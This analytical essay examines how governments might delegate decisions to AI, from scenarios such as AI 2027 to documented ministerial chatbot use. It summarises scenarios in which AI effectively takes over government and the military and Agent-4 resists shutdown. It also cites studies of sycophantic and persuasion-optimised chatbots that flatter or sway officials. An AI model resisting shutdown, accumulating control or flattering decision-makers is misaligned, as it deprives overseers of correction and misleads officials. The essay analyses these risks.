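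In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, one of the writers told a reader that on the moral questions in the scenario's epilogue, "in practice we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". He conceded that making AI philosophically competent enough for this could be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. His remark was about matters such as who owns distant galaxies, not routine administration such as paying benefits. But if officials took the same attitude to hard moral questions in present-day government, the policy layer left to people would clearly shrink.

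Other critics doubt the politics or the technology. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a president who thought AI companies too powerful would not simply take them over, since the legal authority exists and voters dislike the companies. The government would then own the AI, and the plan's wide spread of suppliers might never develop. The writer Timothy B. Lee, quoted by thezvi, finds the whole scenario implausible. He says people disagree sharply about whether superintelligence implies near-omnipotence, and he thinks it doesn't. His doubt also applies to *AI 2027*. If a superintelligent adviser is very good but not nearly omnipotent, officials will sometimes see it fail and will have reasons to keep other advisers.

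### Scenarios with more rivals or less progress

A single company supplies nearly all the important advice in *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain enters 2027 with two strong rivals, each only one month behind. The scenario also departs from the orderly shutdown of Agent-4. A reader of the forum copy identified its two assumptions as that Agent-4 resists and that the US government acts competently. A ministry with three suppliers could put the same question to three models and look into any disagreement. This would help less if the models shared faults, which is quite possible when companies train them in similar ways.

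*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published in July 2025 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses and how far a few developers dominate it. In the first, The Plateau, change is gradual because serious uses of AI need extensive customisation, security reviews and staff training, and investors lose their enthusiasm for ever-larger projects. An office there might stay at level 2 for years, with AI drafting letters that people correct, because moving up would cost more than it saved.

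Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built another five futures from six major uncertainties in *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026. The scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against them. They are therefore useful for planning, but a poor basis for predicting when ministers will choose to delegate. GO-Science also expects the real future to mix elements of each scenario, so no single scenario can be checked as a dated forecast.

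### The steps side by side

None of these scenarios uses the five levels, so the placements below are interpretations. The table gives both the formal and the effective level where they differ.

| Scenario | Year | Function handed over | Level | What makes officials agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | October 2027 | AI research at the leading company | 4 | Inconclusive evidence of danger; China two months behind |
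| Race ending | December 2027 | Advice to cabinet members, leading legislators and commanders | 1, drifting towards 3 | Officials who use it outcompete those who don't |
| Race ending | Mid-2028 | High-level decisions that still need permission | 3 on paper, about 5 in practice | Very persuasive advice and no visible failures |
| Race ending | Mid-2028 | Management of the economic transition | Probably 4 | Rapid growth, high tax revenue, contented citizens |
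| Race ending | 2028 | Military systems; planning in the economic zones | 5 | Arms race with China |
| Race ending | 2029 | Nearly everything, while leaders keep their titles | 5 in practice | Growing trust, and no means of resisting |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | February 2028 | Strategic options on China | 1 | The AI gives better and faster advice than any analyst |
| Slowdown ending | June–July 2028 | Negotiation of a treaty | 3 | Unease at the pace of change; a convincing case that each side can verify the treaty |
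| Slowdown ending | October 2028 | Management of the economic transition; help with drug approval | Probably 4; 2 or 3 for drugs | Good results and a model that researchers believe is aligned |
| *Plan A* | 2030s | Watching other AI systems | 1 | Neither government trusts the other |
| *Plan A* | 2030s | Policy forecasts for voters and politicians | 1 to 3 | Forecasters that people have reason to trust |
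| *Plan A* | About 2040 | Final control of nuclear weapons | 5 | Near-certainty that the AI is aligned; fear of what people might do |

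## Pressures to delegate and forces that resist

Fear of China and competition among officials drive most of the handovers to AI in *AI 2027*. Kulveit and colleagues give three broader reasons why a state might delegate: competition with other states, cheaper and faster administration, and rulers' wish for officials they can control. These pressures affect different parts of government, and a state could be under strong pressure from one and almost none from the others.

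### Rivalry between states

Kulveit and colleagues expect that countries relying on people for defence, economic development or regulation will fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and their suppliers gain most directly from this competition, because governments that fear a rival give them more money. Heads of government and defence ministers decide, often in secret, how much to delegate to AI.

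Refusing to hand decisions to AI puts a country at a disadvantage only if three conditions hold. AI has to do the job much better than people who use it as a tool, because otherwise a general can get most of the advantage at level 2 or 3. The rival has to be adopting AI too, with no agreement to hold back that either side can trust. And the advantage has to come so fast that a country can't wait, watch the rival's mistakes and copy what works. Air defence against a swarm of drones may meet all three conditions, since nobody can approve hundreds of shots a minute, while housing benefit meets none of them.

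Criminals and hackers also put pressure on governments to adopt AI. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, warns that bad actors will outmaneuver a government that adopts AI too slowly, while one that adopts it too fast, with too few safeguards, risks harmful uses such as AI surveillance. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November 2026 that there was evidence of AI assisting a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). That gives the ministry a reason to use AI for security, but not to let it decide who is too ill to work.

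### Cheaper and faster offices

AI systems can work day and night, apply a new regulation almost at once, and may eventually cost less than officials. The treasury and the software supplier gain, as do claimants with ordinary cases, who get an answer sooner. Caseworkers may lose their jobs, and people with unusual cases may get worse decisions. Department heads and finance ministries usually decide whether to adopt these systems, and claimants have little say.

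The strength of this incentive depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a caseworker's decision costs $200 and is wrong 2% of the time, while an AI decision costs $10. A wrong decision costs the office another $2,000, but only if the claimant appeals. If everyone with a wrong decision appeals, caseworkers cost an average of $240 a claim, and AI is cheaper as long as it gets fewer than 11.5% of claims wrong. If only one in five appeals, the office saves money even if the AI gets 49% of claims wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why an office gains more from careless automation when fewer of its claimants are able to appeal.

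Refusing to delegate to AI is expensive if the workload grows faster than the budget and automation still saves money after the office has paid for its errors. Expecting automation can also make it harder to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that once a task looks likely to be automated, companies and workers stop investing in the skills it needs. If a ministry stops recruiting trainee caseworkers because it plans to buy software in five years, it will find it hard to reject the software when the time comes, even if the software is disappointing.

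### Rulers who want obedient officials

If someone controls AI systems successfully, the systems do not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on principle. The ruler gains from this and also decides whether to delegate to them. Officials who might have objected lose influence, as do the citizens they might have protected.

Dictators have a particular reason to want such systems. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general who wins wars is also well placed to mount a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people, and their governments perform badly. AI could replace these subordinates or monitor them, for instance by flagging a change in an official's spending without relying on informants who have their own interests. Gunitsky is sceptical,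 and compares such rulers to a king in a Stanisław Lem fable who has himself mechanically extended through his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him. The king is still betrayed, because his own dreams plot against him when he falls asleep.

Elected leaders can want the same thing. Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* discusses the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk in 2025. People who expect AGI soon and think a bureaucracy's duty is to carry out the leader's programme can easily see AGI as the way to do it. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* argues that Musk's vision was much more about consolidating power than benefiting the public, though another administration could use the same technology better.

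Refusing AI puts a ruler at a disadvantage when officials are actually obstructing the programme and the AI would obey, but a ruler can also act on a mistaken belief about either. This incentive has a limit that the others lack, because a ruler who automates the civil service to gain control also has a strong reason to keep final decisions away from the AI.

### A slow ministry doesn't go bankrupt

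Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This argument fits companies better than governments. In Critch and Russell's story, automated firms undercut those that keep human workers, but a passport office has no competitor, and a minister may respond to long queues by giving it more money. States also rarely disappear, and conquest has hardly ever eliminated one since 1945.

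A ministry doesn't face bankruptcy, so other pressures have to push it to adopt AI. A legislature can cut its budget, and voters can throw out a government over hospital queues. A leader can also order agencies to adopt AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office directed every federal agency to speed up its use of AI and remove barriers to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. A year later, the official inventory listed 3,611 uses.

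All these pressures depend on people who could choose differently. The next president can withdraw an order to adopt AI, which makes it easier to escape than a market price that no single company controls. The competitive argument is therefore fairly strong for armed forces and for the companies that sell to governments, which can go bankrupt and will lobby for sales. It is much weaker for courts, tax offices and benefits offices, where it is a prediction about what ministers and voters will want and can be tested against evidence of their wishes.

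### A model in which delegation feeds on itself

A ministry without competitors might still delegate more each year if each step made the next look sensible. Sahoo (2026) models this mathematically in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Policy myopia is the tendency to respond to visible crises and neglect slow, structural risks. Sahoo assumes that after AGI, the systems that select what officials see will favour whatever attracts attention. In the model, governments rush from crisis to crisis, and human deliberation starts to look too slow. Analysts who might have prevented the next crisis move to emergency work or leave. With fewer people able to question the AI's recommendations, delegating more looks reasonable, and the cycle repeats.

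The main equation is

C(t+1) = C(t) · (1 − δ·D(t) − α·U(t)).

In Sahoo's model, delegating decisions to AI erodes the capacity of people in an institution to contest and change what the AI recommends. Sahoo sets the yearly loss at 8% if all decisions are made without human deliberation, and proportionally less if only some are. Capacity falls by another 9% in any year it goes unused. As capacity falls, the institution delegates more, which speeds up the loss. If AI made every decision and staff never used their skills, capacity would fall by 17% a year and halve in under four years. If AI made half the decisions and staff kept in practice, it would fall by 4% a year and halve in about 17 years.

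In Sahoo's main simulation, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall too low to recover. With other loss rates, it takes 8 to 50 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as registers where people can challenge decisions, only delay this outcome. Sahoo considers the conclusion robust because every version of the simulation ends this way.

But the equation guarantees this result, because nothing in it can raise C. It has no term for hiring, training or a court order to reopen cases. Capacity stays level only if the institution delegates nothing and its staff use their skills every year. If training closed 5% of the gap to full capacity each year, an institution that delegated half its decisions and whose staff kept using their skills would settle at about 56% of its original capacity. Nobody has measured where the threshold lies, so it is unclear whether that would be enough.

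The model rests on very little data. Sahoo takes the loss rates from studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting. One of the papers cited to support a monthly loss of 10–20% in cognitive skills is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". The historical test uses the US federal budget, where spending on prevention reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those figures imply a total budget of about $175 billion, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. Even correct figures would test only whether crises draw money away from prevention, since AI did not allocate these budgets.

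It is still plausible that officials lose skills they don't use. As a remedy, Sahoo proposes deliberate inefficiency, such as protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions themselves.

### People who notice and object

Sahoo's model leaves out resistance, a flaw Jedlička finds in gradual scenarios generally. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that pressures in one area spread to others, which explains why resistance would be hard, but not how people would resist or how often they would succeed.

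Jedlička's first objection is that people respond to what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. Customers who wrongly think a bank is failing, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If the public blames AI for layoffs, politicians will face demands to restrict it, even if bad management caused the layoffs. People then organise, as Jedlička illustrates with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and with recent strikes and bargaining by writers over AI. The workers AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.

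Trends can also reverse, and countries differ. The European Union protects workers and regulates AI more heavily, the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects countries to follow different paths, and doubts the uniform, worldwide loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The expectation of powerful AI might also provoke a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

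Resistance also failed in some of the historical examples. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made frame-breaking punishable by death, and power looms remained in use. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers who wait until AI can replace them may have little bargaining power. Jedlička accepts that gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order. The critique is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into an AI-run state, but it includes no estimate of how likely resistance is to come early enough.

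### Laws, courts, unions and blame

Some laws already restrict delegation. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, though a national law can authorise exceptions if it includes safeguards. Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the official would have had no discretion. The German rule keeps discretionary decisions out of levels 4 and 5, but an office can often satisfy such rules at level 3 by having a person sign the decision.

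Courts can also stop a system outright. In 2020 a court in The Hague ended the use of SyRI, which combined government databases to identify possible benefit fraudsters. The court found that the law behind it did not adequately protect private life.

Recent US Supreme Court rulings have both strengthened and weakened resistance to automation in federal agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the Court has moved power away from these agencies. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law, and moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to courts with juries. These rulings give judges and juries the final say on questions that agencies might otherwise have automated. But in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ended the protection that had kept the president from firing heads of independent agencies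 at will. Without it, they are less likely to refuse a presidential order to automate.

Unions can strike or bargain over staffing, and career officials can object without losing their jobs if the law protects them. Caputo notes that the US government has reclassified some career posts so that it can dismiss the people in them at will, which weakens officials' ability to object as agencies adopt more AI.

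Fear of blame often leads officials to keep existing arrangements. Newspapers rarely name an official who kept a slow process going, but a scandal over a new system can end careers. The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority, which used risk-scoring software among other methods, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Once AI advice becomes normal, though, the same fear may lead officials to follow it, because an official who wrongly overrules the system has to explain why, while one who follows it has an excuse.

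Public opinion on AI is wary but not settled. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and one in ten were more excited than concerned. A minister can infer little from this general worry about how voters would weigh an AI decision tomorrow against a human one in three months.

Some leaders have called for humans to keep control of AI. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), and he wants the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute has also warned that there is no reliable proof that current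 safety methods will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported.

Burnham was talking about self-improving AI, and his principle would restrain ordinary delegation only if governments defined "control" strictly. An office where AI refuses claims and an official can reverse the refusals (level 4) could say that humans remain in control, and so could a minister who signs whatever the AI drafts.

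### Better bureaucracy, or only a busier one

Governments that do hand decisions to AI might not get the smaller bureaucracies they expect. In *AGI's Bureaucratic Future*, Caputo argues that bureaucracy will probably survive powerful AI and may even grow with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, also rejects the idea that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". One reason, according to Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, is that AI will make societies more complex and leave governments with more to manage.

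Governing a complex technology takes expertise, but expert decisions are hard for judges, legislators and the public to follow. Caputo's law article traces this dilemma back to 1887, when Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railways. The law came to require agencies to keep records and give reasons, and these requirements piled up. A recent change to a single number in an air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could make government both more capable and more "scrutable", his word for how well outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it. For example, AI could pick out the assumptions behind a long technical rule so that a judge could test them.

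He would attach three conditions. Agencies would have to document how they chose, tested and updated each AI system. They would also have to go through a new legal process when a change to a model effectively changed the rule it applies. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly.

Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, replies that Caputo describes what agencies can produce but overlooks what they want. If officials make decisions for reasons they don't publish, AI will help them write better justifications for the same decisions, which Caputo, in a note on the exchange, calls "scrutability theater". AI could also flood public consultations with expert-sounding comments that take little effort to produce. Broughel concludes that agencies need to answer for results, which requires reforms that software can't provide.

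His point about incentives is good, but he probably goes too far in treating the public process as largely a formality. He himself cites a survey of 52 federal offices in which almost all said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. In reply, Caputo accepts that greater capability may not bring more accountability and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies directly, which would give officials a reason to behave differently.

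Broughel's view of bureaucracy is more pessimistic than Caputo's but less worrying for human control. If Broughel is right, officials will go on deciding for their own reasons while AI writes the paperwork, and people will keep effective authority. In Caputo's account, agencies and their overseers both depend on AI to understand what the government is doing. Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review of AI decisions may also come to depend on more AI. A court that uses one model to check another's reasoning needs some way to tell whether both are wrong.

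### The state that shrinks instead

Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) instead expects slow governments to break up or retreat to a few core functions, while private organisations take over much of their work. AI would make far more decisions in this future, but mostly outside the state, so the state would not become AI-run.

In Hammond's scenario, regulators can't keep up with economic activity in the early 2030s, and new drugs get stuck in the approval process, so people buy them on grey markets. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and businesses turn to private arbitration with AI judges. Income moves from labour to capital, AI accountants complicate everyone's taxes, and the tax authority audits a much smaller share of returns. By the late 2030s, neighbourhoods buy their own surveillance drones, and the federal government mostly manages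 contracts. Countries with high trust and strong ministries reform in time, but judicial review, Senate procedure, procurement rules and public-sector unions prevent the United States from doing so. In Hammond's account, these obstacles slow delegation to AI inside the state and also speed up the move away from the state.

This also changes the argument about bankruptcy, because a ministry can't go bust but the people it serves may find another provider. Hammond's example is ride-hailing. Taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York City fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as passengers switched to the platforms, and he concludes that control of the market passed from a public commission to private companies. But New York City kept more control than he suggests. In 2018 it capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers.

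Leaving is also much easier for some people than others. A rich family can pay for private schools and security, but someone who needs disability benefit can't buy a substitute, and nobody can choose a private tax authority. The state Hammond describes would lose its wealthier users first and keep the people with the fewest alternatives.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) treated an overbearing state and an absent one as two dangers of AGI. One government could face both if it automated its police and border control while companies and patients learned to avoid its drug regulator.

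## Chatbots as advisers to ministers and senior officials

A minister can consult a chatbot with only a phone, whereas a benefits office that wants AI to refuse claims needs a budget, a supplier and perhaps a new law. Courts, unions and statutes slow delegation elsewhere, but they do little to constrain a private question. Several heads of government have admitted to using AI. The minister still decides, so this is formally the lowest level of delegation. But advice can shift effective authority to the chatbot without anyone noticing, at several points between the minister asking the question and signing the decision.

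### From the question to the signature

Suppose a health minister who is thinking of closing small maternity units asks a chatbot why small units are unsafe. An official who knew the subject might challenge the assumption that they are, but a chatbot may accept it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) traces this tendency to training. Developers tune models on people's ratings of answers, so if raters prefer agreement, the models learn to agree. Niu compares AI advisers to the officials around Chinese emperors. Zhao Gao, a chancellor of the Qin dynasty, once presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. A chatbot doesn't agree out of fear, but the minister is in a similar position to the emperor because she can't tell whether the agreement she hears reflects the evidence.

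A chatbot can also affect which facts a minister sees. Many systems search a collection of documents and give the model only those that most closely match the question. A study of women who gave birth in ambulances might rank low because it is mostly about transport. The minister can check the documents that the answer cites, but she doesn't see the ones the search left out. Niu compares this to the Tang dynasty, when palace eunuchs who carried papers to the emperor came to decide which he read first. If a report of famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision. Niu also cites 2024 tests in which leading legal research tools gave false information in 17–33% of answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, but even a summary with no errors can leave out an important study.

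The answer might then list three ways to close the units: within a year, over three years, or after buying more ambulances. It might omit the option of keeping them open with visiting doctors. The minister may reject two of the listed options after a long argument with her staff and feel, reasonably, that she has made a decision.

Finally, the minister asks the chatbot to draft a statement to parliament. Approving the draft takes a minute, while rejecting it means someone has to write another. Ming emperors faced the same choice after the first of them abolished the post of prime minister in 1380. Secretaries attached a slip to each document with a proposed reply. The emperor could write his own in red ink, but he usually approved theirs.

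In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior can master a file by spending time on it. But if one AI system supplies both the file and the draft, more reading may only teach the minister the system's version. Niu therefore wants official systems to record which documents they found and left out, with a reason for each. Niu also wants decision-makers to record their reasons before approving important drafts, and every recommendation to come with a case against it. These rules could work for software a ministry buys but would not cover an app on the minister's phone.

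Niu tested one implication of the theory on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a country put more of its public services online, a public database of AI failures was less likely to list any from that country. A rise of 0.1 on a United Nations index of online services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Niu suggests that smoothly run administrations make failures less visible, but accepts that these countries may simply be safer. The main estimate misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and a version that meets it relies on six countries. The study also concerns online public services, such as tax forms, which are very different from AI advice to ministers.

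### Many officials, few models

Human advisers are often wrong, but they tend to be wrong in different ways, so a government that asks several of them can catch some of the mistakes. Suppose n advisers each estimate next winter's hospital admissions, with errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging the estimates of

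n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

fully independent advisers. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty advisers are worth about seven independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two, and if all twenty pass on the same chatbot's estimate, they are worth one.

Switching between brands of chatbot helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study used test questions rather than policy problems, and newer models have replaced the ones it covered, but the result gives little reason to expect better models to differ more in their mistakes.

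The same chatbot could easily advise treasury officials in Finland and Brazil, who rarely share a human adviser, so both could end up with its blind spots. Human advisers also share blind spots, especially if they all went to the same few universities. An update by the chatbot's supplier could change the advice to every department overnight. A parliamentary committee that checks a ministry's plan with the model that helped to write it may well miss the same problem the ministry missed.

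As a partial remedy, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suggests trying several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she asks people from several academic backgrounds about hard problems (Bryson 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). Singapore gives its officials an idea-generation tool built on several models, according to the Institute for Government, a British think tank.

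### President Lee asks Gemini

Bryson was answering a journalist's questions about the most public case so far. Since January 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has called for the heads of investigative agencies to attend cabinet meetings, which they had not customarily done. On 20 October the head of a new agency for serious crimes attended. Opponents objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president or his government. The next day, Lee posted answers from Google's chatbot to X under the heading "I asked Gemini", as Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*.

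Lee had asked an AI whether the heads of that agency and of the prosecution service could attend. The AI's answer was that the objection was sophistry that denied the president's legal power to supervise the administration, according to 凤凰网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. The newspaper then asked Gemini whether the practice was right, and Gemini answered that it was uncommon and that such officials were not, in principle, among the attendees. An opposition politician, Kim Jae-won, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality and was warned that it could. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

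The answers conflict less than the politicians suggested, because Lee asked what the law allows and Kim asked about public confidence, and a practice can be lawful but unwise. Still, each got an answer that suited the question. Niu predicts that a model's answers will vary more with the user's wording than with the facts. Answers that politicians picked to win an argument can't test that prediction, but they do show how easily a user can find support for a position.

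Gemini probably had no effect on the decision. According to 박 (2026), in *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐*, Lee's office pointed out that he had made the same argument in cabinet on 13 October. The office insisted that he had only checked facts about the law. Lee said he already knew the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics were contradicting basic facts.

Critics quoted in 이 (2026), *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*, asked why President Lee had published a private company's chatbot answer rather than an official legal opinion. Their question is a good one, because parliament can summon a government lawyer and ask how she reached her view. Bryson adds that even when a chatbot lists sources, there is no reason to believe that its answer came from them, so somebody has to check. Lee made that possible by publishing the answer. According to Han (2026), *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump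 isn't telling*, Donald Trump told reporters in September that he used AI but, when they asked how, replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that".

### What other governments have disclosed

The fullest record of a minister's questions to a chatbot comes from Britain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first refused to release the ChatGPT history of its secretary of state, Peter Kyle. His private and official chats shared one account, and separating them would have taken more than the 24 hours of work the law requires, according to DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). A narrower request succeeded in March 2025.

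DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which of them had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion means, and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum". The only question about policy was why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI.

ChatGPT's answer listed ten reasons, including a lack of government support. It also suggested solutions Kyle hadn't asked for, such as grants, subsidies and collaborations with technology companies, but not leaving firms alone until AI was worth the cost to them. A trade association might have given him a similar list, but he would have known that it was lobbying him.

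Nothing in the released log connects the answer to a decision. In The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, a government spokesperson said that Kyle's use of ChatGPT did not replace the comprehensive advice he got from officials. Kyle had called ChatGPT "a very good tutor". Eastern Eye's headline, *Technology secretary Peter Kyle uses ChatGPT to formulate policy decisions*, therefore goes well beyond the evidence. DSIT (2025) stated that none of the department's other ministers had used ChatGPT in an official capacity, and the ONS, Britain's statistics office, gave a similar answer about the National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond.

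Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he quite often used chatbots for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said no sensitive information went into them. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence, and objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Kristersson described the kind of questions he asked but did not mention any decision that a chatbot's answer had changed.

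In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, consulting ChatGPT before a party conference in Wales. The aide had asked how to make Burnham's speech "a little more emotive" (Lloyd, *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*, 2026). Downing Street replied that the aide wanted feedback on a finished draft (New Vision, *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work*, 2026). The government also said that the delivered speech contained none of ChatGPT's suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

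The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest, at least in its announcements. In June 2025 it said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). In January 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said that AI may inform decisions but authority must remain "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The government does not appear to have published what the system has advised or how often ministers followed it. Ministers have to choose to consult an app, but they receive a standing adviser's analysis without asking. If it advises against a plan and they proceed anyway, they may later have to explain why.

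### How far AI advice shifts judgement

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on ministers, but Fisher, Feng and colleagues describe a fairly similar one in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats. Participants gave opinions on political topics and, acting as a city's mayor, divided its spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They discussed their choices with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Those given a biased chatbot moved significantly towards its position, even when they supported the other party. People who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less.

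Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors could consult AI recommendations when making their diagnoses. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. The study shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice, because real advice is seldom wrong half the time.

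The best evidence on officials is older and more reassuring. In a 2023 study of 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. But the childcare benefits scandal had just made Dutch officials wary of algorithms, and a bare prediction is easier to resist than a chatbot that can answer objections.

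Developers can also make chatbots more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different instructions by up to 27%. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so a minister has less reason to trust an answer because it is convincing.

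Flattery would affect a government differently from political slant, because a flattered minister would keep her own policy but lose the chance to discover that it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better.

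A slanted model pulls many officials in one direction, which gives more influence to whoever trained it. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of 30 political questions. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study measured how the answers looked to readers, not whether they were wrong, and companies have since changed their models.

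These experiments show that a chatbot conversation can change what people decide, but they provide much weaker evidence about a minister who also hears from officials, opponents and journalists over several weeks.

### The case for a second opinion

Ministers depend on human advisers, who have interests of their own. Departments defend their budgets, political aides want promotion and lobbyists want contracts. A minister who suspects that officials have left an option out of a briefing can ask a chatbot for it in seconds. Legislators with few staff may gain even more. Han reports that Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post he uses ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Laura Gilbert, who used to run the British government's AI incubator, argues for using the new tools (Gilbert, 2026).

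In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a chatbot that tutors well makes it easier for a minister to master a file, so she will master more files and overrule her officials more often. Effective authority would then move from civil servants to the elected politician, which most democrats would welcome. Kristersson's habit of asking chatbots whether he should think the opposite is also a sensible way to use a system that tends to agree with its user.

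This defence works as long as the chatbot adds to the advice a minister gets, but not if her officials use the same chatbot to write the briefing she is checking. Espionage is another risk, which Bryson warns leaders must consider when they use such tools for sensitive matters. A rival who obtained a list of a prime minister's questions would learn a good deal about what the government was planning.

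### What would show more than advice

Kyle, Kristersson and Lee all stayed at level 1, where AI informs and a person decides. In Lee's case, the decision came before the published answer. The UAE's system, as its government announced it, is also at level 1. Burnham's aide approached level 2, where AI drafts, but the government denies using the result. None of these cases resembles the cabinet members in *AI 2027* who consult their AI for hours every day, although private use could be much heavier than the public record suggests.

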